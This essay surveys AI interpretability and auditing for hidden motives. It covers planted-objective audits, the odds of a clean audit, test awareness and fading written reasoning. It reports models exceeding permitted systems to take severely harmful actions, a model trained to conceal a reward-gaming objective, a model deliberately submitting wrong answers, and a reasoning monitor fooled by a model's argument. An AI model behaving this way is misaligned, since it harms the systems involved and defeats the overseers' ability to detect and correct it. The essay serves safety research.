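Once people know about a problem, they can build tests for it. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic wrote a similar exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to say how often they would harm a real system.

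### Searching for a hidden objective

Finding a problem that nobody has described is harder to study, because researchers can't easily tell what an audit has missed. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues got around this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting a problem and asking other people to find it.

Companies often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began to exploit errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models as well as the specific behaviors it was trained on. Finally, they trained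 it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

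The result suggests that access to the weights and training data helps, but four teams are too few to show how much. The successful teams had both, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The data may have been especially helpful because it contained documents describing the errors that the model exploited. If a motive developed by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

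The teams had the further advantage of knowing that there was something to find. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise of this kind in which the teams had to figure out what was wrong with a model. They could keep looking until they found something, whereas an auditor of a new model doesn't know whether anything is wrong. An AI agent with an NLA but no training data did much worse than the successful teams, finding a similar planted motive only 12 to 15 per cent of the time.

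The 2026 incidents were a more realistic test, and the auditors failed it. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning that its models were this severely misaligned. The company had complete access to the models and its own interpretability tools, but it had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. More access wouldn't have helped unless someone had thought of that situation or had a method that could find the tendency without recreating it.

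### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found any problem that existed. Suppose that 10 per cent of a certain kind of model have a hidden motive, and that an auditing method detects 15 per cent of hidden motives and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden motive. The method catches 15 of them, and the other 985 models pass. Of those that pass, 85 have a hidden motive, so passing the audit lowers the chance of a hidden motive only from 10 per cent to about 8.6 per cent.

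A method that finds 95 per cent of motives would miss only five. Of the 905 models that passed, about 0.6 per cent would have a hidden motive. More generally, if p is the chance of a motive before the audit and d is the share of motives that the method finds:

chance of a motive after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The 10 per cent figure is only for illustration, since nobody knows how common hidden motives are. The detection rate is also uncertain. Researchers can measure it on motives they have planted, but those that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find.

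False alarms make the results less informative still. If the weaker method also flags 5 per cent of the models without a hidden motive, it raises 45 false alarms along with its 15 correct ones. Only a quarter of the flagged models then have a hidden motive, and a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one only to about 9 per cent. Auditors therefore need a way to confirm what they find, such as changing the suspected cause and observing whether the behaviour changes.

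Repeating a weak audit helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because attempts that use the same method on the same model tend to miss the same things. If they were independent, 19 clean audits with a 15 per cent detection rate would be about as reassuring as one with a 95 per cent rate. But if a motive leaves no trace in an NLA's descriptions, all 19 audits could miss it.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how a reassuring result can mislead. It first used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others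 of similar severity. That is encouraging, but a search with only a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four one time in 16.

A model may also retain knowledge that it seems to have lost. Nanda told Wiblin about researchers who edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model even gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, as though the edit had replaced the original fact. But later work found that mentioning the tower could make such a model answer "Rome" to an unrelated question, such as where Barack Obama was born. The edit had apparently drowned out the original fact without removing it. Nanda thinks that methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge often do the same, so a model's failure to produce the knowledge in a test is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

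Auditors can sometimes make narrower claims instead of the strongest one. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in use within the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. All four could be true of a model with a hidden motive it has never acted on, but they are still useful because people can look for evidence against each one. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

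### Models that write down less of their reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers, is still one of the easiest ways to investigate the model. Nanda finds it remarkable that people can learn so much about powerful AI systems by reading their thoughts in English. He also considers this source of information fragile, and warns developers against anything that would make the text less informative.

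Newer models seem to depend less on written reasoning. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that it helps observers less in detecting problems.

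This may be partly because each token gets only one pass through the layers. When a problem takes more steps than that allows, a model benefits from writing down intermediate results and reading them back. A more capable model can do more in each pass and may need to write less. If so, the text could become less informative without anyone intending it.

Models' written reasoning was already incomplete. In a study Nanda worked on, models compared two things, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, and then answered the same question with the order reversed. Their two answers sometimes contradicted each other, and the models wrote a plausible argument for each without mentioning that the order had affected it.

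Models may also recognise tests without saying so. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes Anthropic's use of NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In ten of these, the descriptions indicated test awareness more than 5 per cent of the time, while in most, the model almost never mentioned being tested. The exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is another reason not to treat the lack of any mention in the written reasoning as evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test.

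A model's written reasoning is still valuable, partly because it can influence what the model does. The Decoder describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing statements of test awareness from a model's reasoning made covert actions more frequent, and adding such statements made them less frequent. In the same research, a model wrote down all ten correct answers to a test but submitted only five, and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones. Someone who saw only the final answers might have concluded that the model was bad at the test.

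Nanda argues that critics set too high a standard when they ask whether written reasoning matches everything a model computes. It matters more whether a model could do something complicated and harmful, such as sabotaging a large piece of software, without writing anything that would reveal it. That is probably much harder than giving a biased answer to a short question. But as models get better at unwritten reasoning, they can do more tasks without writing out their steps, and the results for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that this difficulty is becoming less reassuring.

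### Combining evidence

Behavioural tests, written reasoning and probes have different weaknesses:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | What a model does in chosen situations | They cover only the situations that people try, and the model may recognise a test |
| Written reasoning | Plans and reasons that nobody thought to ask about | It omits whatever the model doesn't write, and may contain rationalisations |
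| Probes | A chosen concept, even if the model never mentions it | They cover only the chosen concepts, and a concept can be active without affecting what the model does |

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence that one method can make up for the failures of another. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied closely. A monitor that relied on written reasoning missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. The cyberattack classifiers in the released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, but Anthropic had switched them off for the tests.

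Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss 30 per cent of hidden motives and their misses are independent, only 2.7 per cent of motives escape all three. But if a fifth of motives are of a kind that all three methods always miss, and the misses are independent for the rest, each method could still miss 30 per cent overall, while about 20 per cent of motives would escape all three. If the chance of a hidden motive was 10 per cent to begin with and all three methods found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.3 per cent in the first case but only to about 2.2 per cent in the second.

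The three methods are likely to share some failures. A model that recognises a test may change both its behaviour and what it writes. People won't write a test or train a probe for a problem they haven't imagined. Companies also increasingly use AI models to grade the results of all three methods, so the same grading mistake could affect them all. Anthropic relied heavily on such graders in its investigation. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will affect both sides of a comparison.

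Of the three kinds of evidence, only evidence from activations doesn't depend on what the model says or does, so it could be valuable when a model behaves well and writes nothing suspicious. But Barez and colleagues think it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with important failures that behavioural methods handle badly. The incident investigation supports their doubt, because its internal evidence was much weaker than the evidence from its experiments with edited transcripts.

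OpenAI compares its fixed tests with what models do in training and real use, and also has AI agents search for situations that make models misbehave. Observing real use is helpful because there is no test for the model to recognise. However, these observations can't show how a model will behave in a situation that hasn't happened yet, and they are a poor way to measure the likelihood of a rare disaster because they require waiting for one to happen.

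### Whether to aim for full understanding

In April 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the ambitious goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared this to a brain scan that would reveal flaws such as a tendency to lie or seek power, so that developers could treat the problem and scan the model again. He said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated version working on very advanced models in five to ten years.

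By December 2026 the goal for 2027 looked very unlikely. Anthropic's audits had missed serious problems, and its interpretability evidence about those problems was weak. Even a method that found most problems might not be enough to show that a model had none. If a method found 60 per cent of hidden motives, a clean result would lower the chance that a model had one from 10 per cent to about 4.3 per cent. Such a method would still be a great help in finding problems to fix, which may be all that Amodei meant.

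Nanda had already stopped expecting interpretability to provide robust guarantees. He told Wiblin that finding deceptive models with medium reliability would be incredibly helpful, and that people should combine it with other safeguards. According to the interview's summary, he used to see a small chance that the field would make an enormous difference, and now sees a large chance that it will make a moderate one.

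On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work instead on practical problems that might help advanced AI go well. Nanda and colleagues explain that progress on complete reverse-engineering had disappointed them. Most existing methods struggled with large models that use tools, work in complex environments and reason at length. Models had also started to show the kinds of behaviour that safety researchers worry about, so the team could study that behaviour directly.

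The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong things. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, usually by trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful. The team learned more when it tried using autoencoders for specific tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts. It now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, trying the simplest method first, and developing a more complicated one only if that fails. The team still welcomes exploratory research, but typically limits it to two weeks before looking for a task that could test the new idea.

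Success on a measurable task can also mislead researchers. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions but miss strategic deception. They recommend regularly asking how a task might differ from the real goal. This is good advice, but it requires researchers to anticipate how future models will differ from present ones, which is much of what they hoped to learn from interpretability.

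Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how these work together, but over the previous year had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic needs to explain recent misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect future models. The decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

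Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal of understanding a network's underlying mechanisms in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that people who don't understand a system may only be able to treat the symptoms of a fault instead of finding its cause. He also argues that an explanation of the mechanism should be more likely to hold in untested situations. Gao thinks the field is making progress towards this goal because researchers are finding simpler circuits that also pass stricter tests of faithfulness.

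The 2026 incidents partly support his argument. Anthropic could build a test for the problem once it knew about it, but fully understanding the model might have revealed the problem beforehand. His approach is also one of the few that could eventually support a claim that a model has no serious problems. But researchers have demonstrated it only on simple tasks in small models, and weight-sparse models still require far too much compute to replace ordinary ones. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the ambitious approach will work with more time, and don't want everyone to abandon it. They regard it as one of several uncertain approaches worth pursuing, and would judge it by how much it helps with practical tasks.

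Dan Hendrycks agrees with Gao that current methods leave too much unexplained, but his compression argument leads him to nearly the opposite conclusion, and he prefers top-down methods. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, researchers using such methods needed only a single direction to show that the test results were misleading. The methods' main limitation, which the audit also illustrates, is that researchers have to know which pattern to look for.

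How soon advanced AI arrives affects which of these strategies is best. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and give extra weight to the possibility that AI will match people at most intellectual tasks within two to five years. In that case, a method that takes 15 years to develop would be little use. But if everyone works on problems already seen in today's models, there may be no good methods for problems that first appear in later models. So some researchers have reason to keep working on full understanding, even if they probably won't finish in time.

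AI could also reduce the work needed for full understanding. Cammarata's claim in October 2026 that most neurons are already legible depended on AI tools that could examine them quickly. Mowshowitz found that some people at OpenAI considered Cammarata's essay a historic breakthrough, while many interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought it was merely fine. Anthropic announced its new priorities seven weeks after the essay appeared. If AI agents learn to combine descriptions of individual neurons into accurate predictions about a whole model, both companies would have a strong reason to reconsider.
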